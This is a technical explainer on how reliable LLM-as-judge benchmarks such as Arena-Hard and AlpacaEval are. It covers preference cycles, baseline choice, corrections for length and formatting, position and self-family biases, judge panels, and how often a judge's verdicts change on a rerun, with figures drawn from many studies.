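The judge's instructions also affect its consistency. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason before choosing, the number of inconsistent prompts for the similar models rose from 68 to 153. When they also let it declare ties, the number was 144. Arena-Hard does both, so its judges may be less consistent than the table suggests. Giving the judge a checklist without asking it to reason lowered the number only slightly, from 68 to 64.

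Studies of other texts and judges have found cycle rates that vary widely. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight systems' summaries of 30 news articles. When they judged coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed cycles. A third to a half of the articles still had at least one cycle, because eight summaries make 56 sets of three. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5, so newer judges are not necessarily more consistent.

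Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure of 67.96% non-transitivity for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to an inconsistent group, not the share of sets of three that form a cycle. An answer belongs to such a group if a chain of preferences or ties leads from it to the others and back. Yu and colleagues record a tie whenever swapping the order changes the verdict, so one tie can put a long chain of otherwise well-ordered answers into a group.

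A developer who has compared every pair can count the cycles without a human ranking. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for n competitors, where wᵢ is the number of opponents that competitor i beats:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the number of sets of three competitors. The second term counts the sets without a cycle, in which exactly one competitor beats the other two. For example, if one of four models beats the other three, and those three each win once among themselves, the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

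A low cycle count doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking. A judge that used one random order throughout a run would produce no cycles, but its next run would give a different ranking. In Pokharel and colleagues' tests on decisions about emergency patients and homeless households, a Llama model had the fewest cycles within a run, while a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs.

### Does averaging make cycles harmless?

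Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges produce cycles on individual prompts, but argue that averaging hundreds of verdicts mostly removes the effect. Xu and colleagues' results support this argument. None of the 1,140 possible sets of three among their 20 models formed a cycle in the overall win rates. A cycle did appear when they used a single verdict per prompt with the answers in random order, so some of this consistency came from repeating each comparison and swapping the order.

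Gupta and Kumar tested whether removing cycles would improve rankings. They reversed the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle, then compared the resulting ranking with human ratings of coherence. For two of the four judges, the repaired ranking agreed with the human ratings exactly as well as the plain win rate did. It did better for one judge and worse for the other, each time by a single pair of systems.

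Win rates can depend on the baseline even when there is no outright cycle. In Xu and colleagues' results, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. Sampling error could explain much of this gap, but a few points are enough to change the order of models that are close together.

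Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different one of the models as the baseline each time. On average, 61% of models held the same position in any two of these rankings, and only 20% held the same position in all 20. These percentages make the rankings look less alike than they are. If four pairs of neighbours in a list of 20 swap places, only 60% of models keep their position, but Kendall's tau between the two lists is 0.96. Chance differences between nearly equal models will also cause swaps, even if the judge is perfectly transitive.

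Averaging therefore makes cycles mostly harmless when models clearly differ in overall quality. It helps less when models are close in quality, and not at all when they have different strengths on different kinds of prompt, as in the coding, mathematics and creative-writing example. Adding more prompts in the same proportions would measure that cycle more precisely but not remove it.

### What better designs cost

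The most thorough remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all the results. In Xu and colleagues' study, with AlpacaEval's adjustment for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena from 82.1% to 86.3%, reducing the number of model pairs ranked in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena from 17 to 13. The length adjustment had a much larger effect, raising the correlation for AlpacaEval's single-baseline ranking from 63.2% to 82.1%.

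Xu and colleagues also propose a matchmaking design that needs fewer comparisons than testing all pairs. A new model is first compared with a random opponent, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of its strength. The new model is then repeatedly compared with the untried opponent closest to it in strength, and the estimate is updated each time. It is ranked after about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models on the leaderboard. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from all pairs.

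Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that adding baselines steadily brought the ranking closer to the one obtained by comparing every pair of models. However, a single random baseline already gave an average correlation of 0.92 with that all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 when the strongest model was the baseline, so replacing a bad baseline may help more than adding a second one.

The table compares the costs for 20 models, using Arena-Hard's original price of about $20 per matchup. It assumes the baselines are among the 20 models.

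| Design | Matchups for 20 models | Approximate cost | Matchups to add a 21st model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 19 | $380 | 1 |
| Three baselines | 54 | $1,080 | 3 |
| Matchmaking | 65 | $1,300 | 5 |
| All pairs | 190 | $3,800 | 20 |

The designs without a fixed baseline also let each new model's results change the scores of older ones.

A leaderboard can instead keep a single baseline and replace it when the candidates become too strong for it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using similar leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models as baselines, then checking informativeness on a small sample. In their tests, ten prompts and eight candidates were enough to predict the informativeness of the 22 baselines with a correlation above 0.91. They also recommend publishing the baseline's informativeness with the results.

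Replacing the baseline means judging the old models again or converting their scores. For example, with o3-mini as the baseline, o3 scores 86.8% and o3-mini-high scores 66.1%. With o3 as the baseline instead, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that o3-mini-high would score about 23%. This conversion relies on transitivity, so a careful developer would judge at least a few of the old models again to check it.

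A developer who only wants to know whether a new version improves on the old one can avoid the problem by using the old version as the baseline, because a direct comparison doesn't depend on transitivity. With three models, comparing all pairs takes three matchups, the same number as comparing each with an outside baseline. For comparing one new method with several existing ones, Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest using the new method as the baseline and not ranking the existing methods against each other from the results.

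## Length, formatting, answer order and other biases of the judge

A judge is biased when something other than the quality of the answers regularly changes its verdicts. It might favour long answers, answers with headings and bullet points, whichever answer comes first, or answers from models related to itself. Unlike random errors, a bias doesn't average out, so it can keep a worse model ahead however many prompts a benchmark has.

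Corrections exist for all of these biases, and they make scores harder to manipulate. But they can remove real differences in quality, and they often leave part of the bias in place.

### Asking a model for more detail

Li and colleagues tested how much a candidate's style affects its Arena-Hard score. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a series of one-sentence style instructions, such as to explain things with "as much detail as possible", and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. They then calculated scores from the same verdicts with and without style control, the optional adjustment for length and formatting.

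| Instruction to Llama 3.1 70B | Average length in tokens | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking the model for detailed answers raised its score by 9 points, enough to move it from behind the baseline to ahead. With style control, the detailed answers scored slightly lower than the ordinary ones.

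The adjustment is less exact for formatting. Asking for more markdown barely changed the model's ordinary score but lowered its style-controlled score by almost 7 points. The adjustment apparently subtracted an advantage that the extra headings and bold text hadn't given this model. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, banning markdown lowered the ordinary score from 78.6 to 61.7, and most of that gap remained under style control, where the model scored 75.5 without the ban and 62.5 with it. Either the ban made the answers worse in substance or the adjustment was too small, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

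### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control for the human votes in Chatbot Arena, and Li and colleagues applied it to Arena-Hard's verdicts. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that answer A beats answer B becomes 1/(1 + e^−x), where

x = (θ_A − θ_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

- θ_A − θ_B is the difference in strength between the two models, after allowing for style.
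- z₁ is the difference in length between the two answers.
- z₂, z₃ and z₄ are the differences in how many headings, bold phrases and lists they use.
- Each γ is the effect of that difference on the verdict, which the regression estimates from all the comparisons together.

Each z starts as the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, such as length, divided by the sum of those values. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, that is 20/1,020, or 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or 0.33. The same 20-token gap counts 17 times as much for the short answers, where it doubles the length. LMSYS then puts the four differences on a common scale to make their effects comparable. To get a style-controlled score, it sets every z to zero, which gives the estimated chance of winning if both answers had the same length and formatting.

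In Chatbot Arena, length affected votes far more than formatting did. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit advantage in length, on the scale shared by all four features, therefore raises an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to about 56%. Controlling for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These votes came from people, so humans as well as LLM judges prefer longer answers.

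### AlpacaEval's length control

AlpacaEval adjusts for length but not formatting. In the regression that Dubois and colleagues designed, x has three parts:

x = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh((L_m − L_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ.

The first part is the difference in strength between the candidate m and the baseline b. The second is the effect of length, where L_m and L_b are the lengths of the two answers and s is the standard deviation of the difference in length. Because tanh levels off, an answer that is already much longer gains little from being longer still. The third part accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline, where γ is the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length part to zero gives the length-controlled win rate.

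Unlike Arena-Hard's method, this one uses the absolute difference in length, so 20 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. It also fits most of the regression separately for each candidate, so adding a new model doesn't change older scores.

Dubois and colleagues tested length control by asking models to be concise or detailed. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, compared with its own ordinary answers, won 22.9% of the time when concise and 64.3% when detailed. Length control narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. For GPT-4's June 2023 version, the range narrowed only from 13.8 percentage points (9.4–23.2%) to 12.2 (21.6–33.8%). Across 38 models, length control raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

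Answers with no real content have also scored highly on benchmarks of this kind, so adjusting for style doesn't make a score safe from manipulation.

### When length is part of the request

Both methods estimate what the judge would prefer if the two answers had the same length. This makes sense if the longer answer only repeats itself, but less sense if the extra length contains something useful. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute to length some of the judge's preference that was due to correctness.

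Length and form matter even more in summaries and stories, because they are part of what the user asked for. If someone asks for a 20-word summary of the Omagh article, a 60-word summary has failed, and comparing it with a 20-word one as if they were the same length hides that failure. A 300-word story and a 2,000-word story on the same theme will differ in plot and character as well as style.

Using one length coefficient for every prompt can also leave biases uncorrected when they differ between prompts. If a judge favours longer explanations and, just as strongly, shorter summaries, the two effects cancel out, the estimated coefficient is close to zero, and the adjustment corrects neither.

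For summaries, evaluators can avoid length bias by making every candidate write to the same length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize 200 Guardian science articles in a tenth of the original length. The first drafts often missed the target. GPT-OSS 120B came within 10% of it for 60% of articles, and GLM-4.5 Air for only 7%. When four LLM judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

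The researchers then had a program count the words and send each summary back for revision until it met the target. The average difference in length fell to about one word, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Enforcing the length this way is a better control than a regression when length is a requirement. But the result doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to favour the longer drafts, because 13 words are enough for another fact and the study had no human ratings. Revising a summary several times can also change what it says.

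*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests separately how judges respond to filler and to missing content. It first measures whether they prefer a padded answer to the original, with zero meaning no preference. Three judges tended to prefer the padded answer, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44, while Claude scored −0.12, which means it tended to prefer the original. All four were good at recognizing real omissions, preferring the complete answer to a cut-down version 88% to 100% of the time.

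### Is length bias disappearing?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, conclude that length bias is a much smaller practical concern than it was. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026. On pairs of answers from MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, they tested only one judging prompt and switched off or limited many models' built-in reasoning.

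Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 on their first drafts. Both studies used GPT-4o mini and GPT-OSS 120B as judges, so the difference must come from the texts, the prompts or how the researchers calculated the correlation.

The figures from Norman and colleagues are also surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02. Even a fair judge might show a somewhat larger correlation, because longer answers are often more complete. Such small values for all 21 judges may partly reflect how the measure works. Anyone comparing summaries should still check for length bias.

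### Style and substance

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) argued in *Style Outweighs Substance* that Arena-Hard's judges gave more weight to style than to whether an answer was true. They changed the judging prompt so that the judge gave separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style as well as an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.999 with their style scores, 0.881 with their correctness scores and 0.114 with their conciseness scores.

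They also altered the answers of their highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The table shows how much of its original score the model lost.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The heavy penalty for short answers fits AlpacaEval's results, but the rest of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The same judge gave the style and overall verdicts, so its general impression of an answer could have shaped both. The changes also differ in size, since one wrong fact can leave most of a long answer correct, while a sarcastic rewrite affects every sentence.

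Judges have since become much better at finding errors. Norman and colleagues also tested judges on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. GPT-4o mini, the judge Feuer and colleagues used for the altered answers, agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On DSArena, recent judges also gave correctness more weight than human voters did.

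These results suggest that today's best judges would penalize a major error more heavily than GPT-4o mini did. However, JudgeBench doesn't deliberately give the wrong answer a better style, as the 2024 experiment did. It also tests factual and technical correctness, which matters less in a story than in a summary.

### Why swapping the order produces ties

Judging each pair in both orders, as Arena-Hard does, stops position bias from helping one model more than the other. But the result is often a tie, even when one answer is better.

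*The Format is the Filter* (2026) helps explain why. The five verdicts run from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favouring whichever answer comes first. If q is the judge's preference for the candidate's answer and b is its preference for the first position, the verdict is q + b when the candidate comes first and −q + b when it comes second. Half the difference between the two verdicts is q, and half their sum is b.

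Suppose the judge mildly prefers the candidate's summary of the Omagh article, with q = 0.4, but has a stronger preference for the first position, with b = 1. The two verdicts should be 1.4 and 0.6, but the judge can only choose from five labels, so both are rounded to 1, "the first answer is slightly better". Half the difference between them is now zero, and the pair counts as a tie. Swapping the order removed the position bias, but rounding had already erased the preference for the candidate.

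These ties pull win rates towards 50%. If a candidate deserves to win on 70% of prompts but the judge chooses by position on half of them, its win rate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50%, or 60%. If every candidate's lead shrinks by the same proportion, the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between candidates are smaller and harder to detect.

*DIAL* (2026) describes an alternative that includes answer order in the Bradley–Terry model. The difference in strength θ becomes θ + δ when the candidate comes first and θ − δ when it comes second. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the candidate wins 92% of the time in first place and 18% in second, an average of 55%. Estimating δ separately recovers θ and shows that the candidate would win 62% of the time without position bias. The method assumes that the bias is about equally strong on every prompt, and it cannot recover θ if the judge always picks the first answer.

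### How large position bias is now

Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%, with every pair shown in both orders. On MT-Bench, the results varied widely:

| Judge | Distance from 50%, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 |

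The official judge for Arena-Hard 2.0 is a Gemini 2.5 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash are at nearly opposite ends of this table. The two most biased judges were also the most repeatable, with agreement between runs of 0.988 and 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Repeatability is not evidence that a judge is fair, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

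Older open models were often worse. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four model families from 2024 and found that swapping the order of the answers reversed the winner in 55.4% of pairs overall and 78.8% for Gemma 2. Random inconsistency can't easily explain rates this high. If a judge independently chooses a given answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, it reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

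Position bias also depends on the kind of text. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% on MT-Bench. But when it compared news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders on one.

Zarei and colleagues found that judges usually favoured the summary placed next to the article in the prompt. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the article came last, the model did so on only 7% of pairs, and it more often picked whichever summary came second in both orders.

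They also tried to reduce this inconsistency by letting judges call the summaries equal, but that alone made overall verdicts less consistent in six of eight settings. When judges compared the summaries on one criterion at a time, allowing ties and asking for a written analysis before the verdict reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from ties, though. Judges called the summaries equal in both orders on more than half of the comparisons and picked a consistent winner on only 9% to 29%. Without human ratings, it is unclear how many of the tied summaries really were equally good.

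Position bias can also interact with formatting. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges correctly gave a tie when two plain answers were identical, but the order of the answers began to affect the verdict when one contained formatting that looked like citations. A test with identical answers can therefore miss a bias that appears in real comparisons. Style control adds up separate effects and has no term for an interaction like this.

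### Preference for related models

A judge may favour its own answers or those of other models from the same developer. Li and colleagues looked for this bias by comparing Arena-Hard's ranking with the human ranking of models on hard prompts in Chatbot Arena. They first used GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, then combined its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Positive numbers in the table mean the judges ranked a model higher than people did.

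| Model | GPT-4 Turbo alone | With Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0314 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0613 | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 0314 | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, the GPT models placed an average of 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and the Claude models one place lower. With Gemini as a second judge, the GPT models placed 0.4 places lower and the Claude models 0.5 higher. (The paper gives −0.8 and 0.4 for Claude, apparently because it divided by five models instead of four.) Adding Gemini removed the tilt towards GPT models, but it didn't bring these nine models closer to their human ranks. The shifts totalled seven places with one judge and eight with two.

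Shifts in rank are also weak evidence of favouritism, because a judge can disagree with people for other reasons. Awuni and colleagues use a better test, which compares how different judges treat the same candidate. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available wins, while the other three judges gave them 42.1%, a difference of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0%, while the others gave them 54.4%. The difference is again 7.6 points, although 49.7% looks neutral on its own and 62.0% looks heavily biased. The average difference across the four families was 6.7 points.

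Familiarity may explain part of this. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because predictable text may also be better in ways that affect the judge's choice.

Other studies disagree about how common the bias is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared eight answers to medical questions and found that judges ranked their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Zarei and colleagues found no overall sign that GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own summaries. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference among Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models after allowing for human ratings of the same answers. The effect seems to depend on the models and the task, so no single correction will fit every benchmark.

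In Arena-Hard, a judge could also favour the baseline. If GPT-4.1 is the judge and prefers OpenAI's style, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline would lower the scores of candidates from other companies. For OpenAI's own candidates, the preference would apply to both answers and roughly cancel out.

### What a panel of judges can fix

Using judges from several model families limits how much one judge's preferences can affect the result. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tested a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, on Arena-Hard's prompts. GPT-4, judging alone, ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Chatbot Arena voters ranked it fourth. The panel cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4, and its ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.778 compared with 0.667. However, GPT-3.5 alone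 reached 0.730, so more than half of the improvement did not require a panel.

A panel can't remove a bias that its members share. If every judge favours longer answers, so will their average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine judges made the same mistakes on questions with known answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges with an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

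k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question in the whole set.

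## Whether the same comparison gives the same verdict twice

A judge can give a different verdict when run again on the same two answers. How much this matters depends on whether the evaluator uses the average over hundreds of prompts or the outcome on each one.

Suppose a candidate wins the first five prompts of a ten-prompt test and loses the other five. When the same judge compares the same answers again, the candidate loses prompt 5 and wins prompt 6. Its win rate is still 50%, but two of the ten outcomes have changed. The test–retest disagreement, the share of prompts whose outcome changes when the identical setup runs again, is therefore 20%.

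### Running an identical setup again

Yorke measured both kinds of reliability by repeating GPT-4.1 mini's matchup with the baseline, o3-mini, on the 500 hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. GPT-4.1 judged the same two sets of answers each time. The main runs were all done on one day in October 2026, using one dated version of GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next word, so identical inputs should give identical outputs. The outputs of models on commercial services still vary, however. A likely reason is that these services process many customers' requests together, which can change how the numbers inside the model are rounded.

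Three runs with Arena-Hard's standard instructions gave scores about a point apart, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome from one run to another. Most of these changes were between a tie and a win. Only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other.

The changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's. Chance alone would produce about this much cancellation. If 105 outcomes each move in a random direction, the two totals typically differ by about √105, or 10. Most moves are worth half a win, so the win rate would shift by about 5 wins in 500, or one percentage point.

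A shift that small can still change a model's place on a leaderboard. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring, GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models in Yorke's three runs, because several models ranked near it scored within about two points of each other.

Most of the outcomes that changed were close. The table groups prompts by margin, the size of the average verdict on the scale from −2 to 2, regardless of which model it favours. The margins come from a separate run.

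| Margin | Outcomes that changed on a rerun |
|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 43.4% |
| 0.5 | 33.8% |
| 1 | 17.6% |
| 1.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |

If the judge calls a tie in one order and slightly prefers one answer in the other, the prompt counts as a win for that answer. This rule explains little of the disagreement, since counting those prompts as ties lowers it only from 21.2% to 19.3%.

Decisive verdicts can reverse too. One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could test both models' code. The candidate's program failed all three examples, while the baseline's passed them all. GPT-4.1 gave the failing program a decisive win in May, then reversed that verdict in August under the same instructions. Those two runs didn't specify a dated version of the model, so OpenAI may have updated it in between.

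### Changing the judge's instructions

Yorke also varied three parts of the judge's instructions:

- Criteria: Arena-Hard's own, or a version that puts accuracy first.
- Output: reasoning followed by a label, or the label alone.
- Context: nothing, or a sentence saying that the prompt is a coding task.

Together these make eight setups. The standard one ran three times and the others twice each, for 17 runs in total.

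Two setups will disagree on some prompts because the judge varies from run to run. To allow for this, Yorke took the share of prompts on which a setup and the standard one disagreed, and subtracted the average of their test–retest disagreement rates. For the accuracy-first criteria, that is 26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2, or about 6.7 points. The last column of the table shows this excess.

| Setup | Change in score | Test–retest disagreement | Outcomes that differ from the standard setup | Excess, in points |
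|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 21.2% | – | – |
| Coding sentence | +0.47 | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Accuracy first, coding sentence | −0.35 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 |
| Label only, coding sentence | −3.52 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 |
| All three changes | −3.71 | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 |

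Putting accuracy first among the criteria barely changed the score, but it changed more outcomes than a rerun did. Someone who looked only at the score would miss this effect.

The coding sentence had a weaker effect and mostly changed verdicts on the mathematics prompts, where it is false. On the coding prompts alone, the excess was 2.2 points, which Yorke could not distinguish from zero.

Asking the judge for the label alone raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%, and three-quarters of the outcomes that changed became ties. If ties had replaced wins and losses in proportion, the score would have moved closer to 50 without crossing it. Instead, it fell to 49.4, so the judge also became less favourable to the candidate. We can't attribute these changes to the missing explanation alone, because the shorter instructions also no longer told the judge to write its own answer and correct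 mistakes.

The label-only setups were by far the most repeatable. A long analysis gives small numerical differences many more chances to change a word, and with it the rest of the argument, than a label alone does. But repeatability doesn't make the short verdicts better. A judge can be consistent and still biased, and the most repeatable setup here returned a tie on 52.7% of prompts.

Across all 17 runs, only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete results, or 26.4%, kept the same outcome throughout.

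Replacing the judge model had a larger effect than putting accuracy first. In the May runs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the score by 3.97 points and changed 35.0% of outcomes. These comparisons are less controlled because each judge ran only once and the judges' settings differed.

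The study has three main limitations. It uses one pair of models, which Yorke chose because their published scores were nearly level. A less even pair would probably show fewer changed verdicts. GPT-4.1 is the only judge in the controlled runs. Almost none of the prompts has a verified right answer, so the results show how often verdicts change but not which ones are correct.

### Why another study found fewer changes

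Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found much lower rates. The judges compared ten candidates with the usual baselines of the original Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The table shows how often two runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
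| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini's instability was again concentrated in a minority of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Its verdict varied across ten runs on 12.5% of them, and on those, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

Several differences in design could explain why Yorke's 21.2% is so much higher:

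- Closeness: Ayyagari's candidates varied widely in strength, so fewer of the comparisons were close calls.
- Verdicts per outcome: Yorke combined two verdicts for each prompt, one per answer order, while Ayyagari used a single fixed order. If each verdict has a 5% chance of changing, about 10% of prompts will have at least one changed verdict.
- Labels: Arena-Hard's judge chooses from five labels and Ayyagari's chose from three. With five, a move from "slightly" to "significantly" better in one order can turn a combined tie into a win.
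- Stored results: Ayyagari didn't prevent the service from reusing earlier outputs, which would make the judges look more stable than they are.
- Judge: GPT-4.1 was not among the four.

Yorke suggests that output format may matter most, because the label-only setups, at 2.0% to 7.0%, fall within Ayyagari's range. However, Ayyagari's judges also wrote an explanation before each verdict. If format is the reason, the important difference may be the length of the analysis, since Arena-Hard's judge first has to write its own full answer.

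Other results support the explanation based on closeness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested GPT-4.1 mini at temperature zero on 29 closely matched pairs of answers. The model departed from its own majority verdict in 7.9% of trials, so two trials of the same pair would disagree up to about 15% of the time. Harder comparisons also seem less repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that 16 judges' agreement with themselves averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, where 1 is perfect.

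Ayyagari's rankings were more stable than the individual verdicts, as in Yorke's study, but not for every judge. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always ranked the same model first, but its top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs.

Changing the judge affected the results more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini as the judge, 12 held in every run, but only eight held in every run with every judge. Some of the disagreement between judges may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the candidates' Arena-Hard answers.

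### Rewording and redesigning the judge

The accuracy-first criteria changed what the judge was supposed to value, so some change in its verdicts was intended. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested instructions that differ only in wording, such as asking whether a statement is "accurate" instead of "factually correct". The study gave 25 judges each item under two wordings, repeated the identical wording as a control, and measured how much lower agreement was between the two wordings than between the repeats.

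The loss was 4.5 points when judges picked the better of two responses, 3.4 when they picked the more relevant of two passages, and 18.1 when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Merging the five ratings into two groups removed about 59% of the loss for coherence ratings, so a large part of it came from having more categories to move between. Arena-Hard's five labels also leave more room for movement than a choice between two responses.

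The evidence for the pairwise tasks is weaker than these averages suggest. Many of the judges came from the same developers. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could not establish that the loss on either pairwise task was above 2 points. They also tested no OpenAI models.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, studied the kinds of mistakes judges make by having ten models check answers to 600 difficult questions against a verified solution. They used three levels of detail in the prompt and two levels of reasoning effort. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but this figure is partly circular because, for 553 of the questions, the "correct" verdict was the one that at least 90% of the judging setups had given.

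Their more useful finding is that leniency, the share of a judge's errors that accept a wrong answer, fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one, while accuracy hardly changed. Two setups can therefore be about equally accurate but differ in how many of their errors let wrong answers through, which matters to anyone who uses a judge to screen answers.

On the 47 questions where the setups disagreed most, switching the judge model changed 36.5% of verdicts, and switching the level of detail changed 17.5%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't rerun any setup unchanged, so an unknown part of both figures is ordinary variation between runs. Their judges also labelled single answers as correct or incorrect, so the percentages may not carry over to pairwise judging.

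### When single verdicts matter

A developer comparing two systems needs a stable average, so a judge that changes a fifth of its outcomes at random is good enough if the systems differ by more than a point or two. Repeating the run does little to reduce the uncertainty, because the choice of prompts usually contributes more of it than the judge does. In Ayyagari's analysis, a perfectly repeatable judge would have left nearly as many neighbouring models too close to separate as the actual judge did.

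Other uses depend on the individual verdicts. In a regression test, a developer looks for prompts on which a new version does worse than the old one. Between Yorke's first two standard runs, 49 outcomes moved in the baseline's favour even though neither model's answers had changed. A developer could mistake those changes for regressions.

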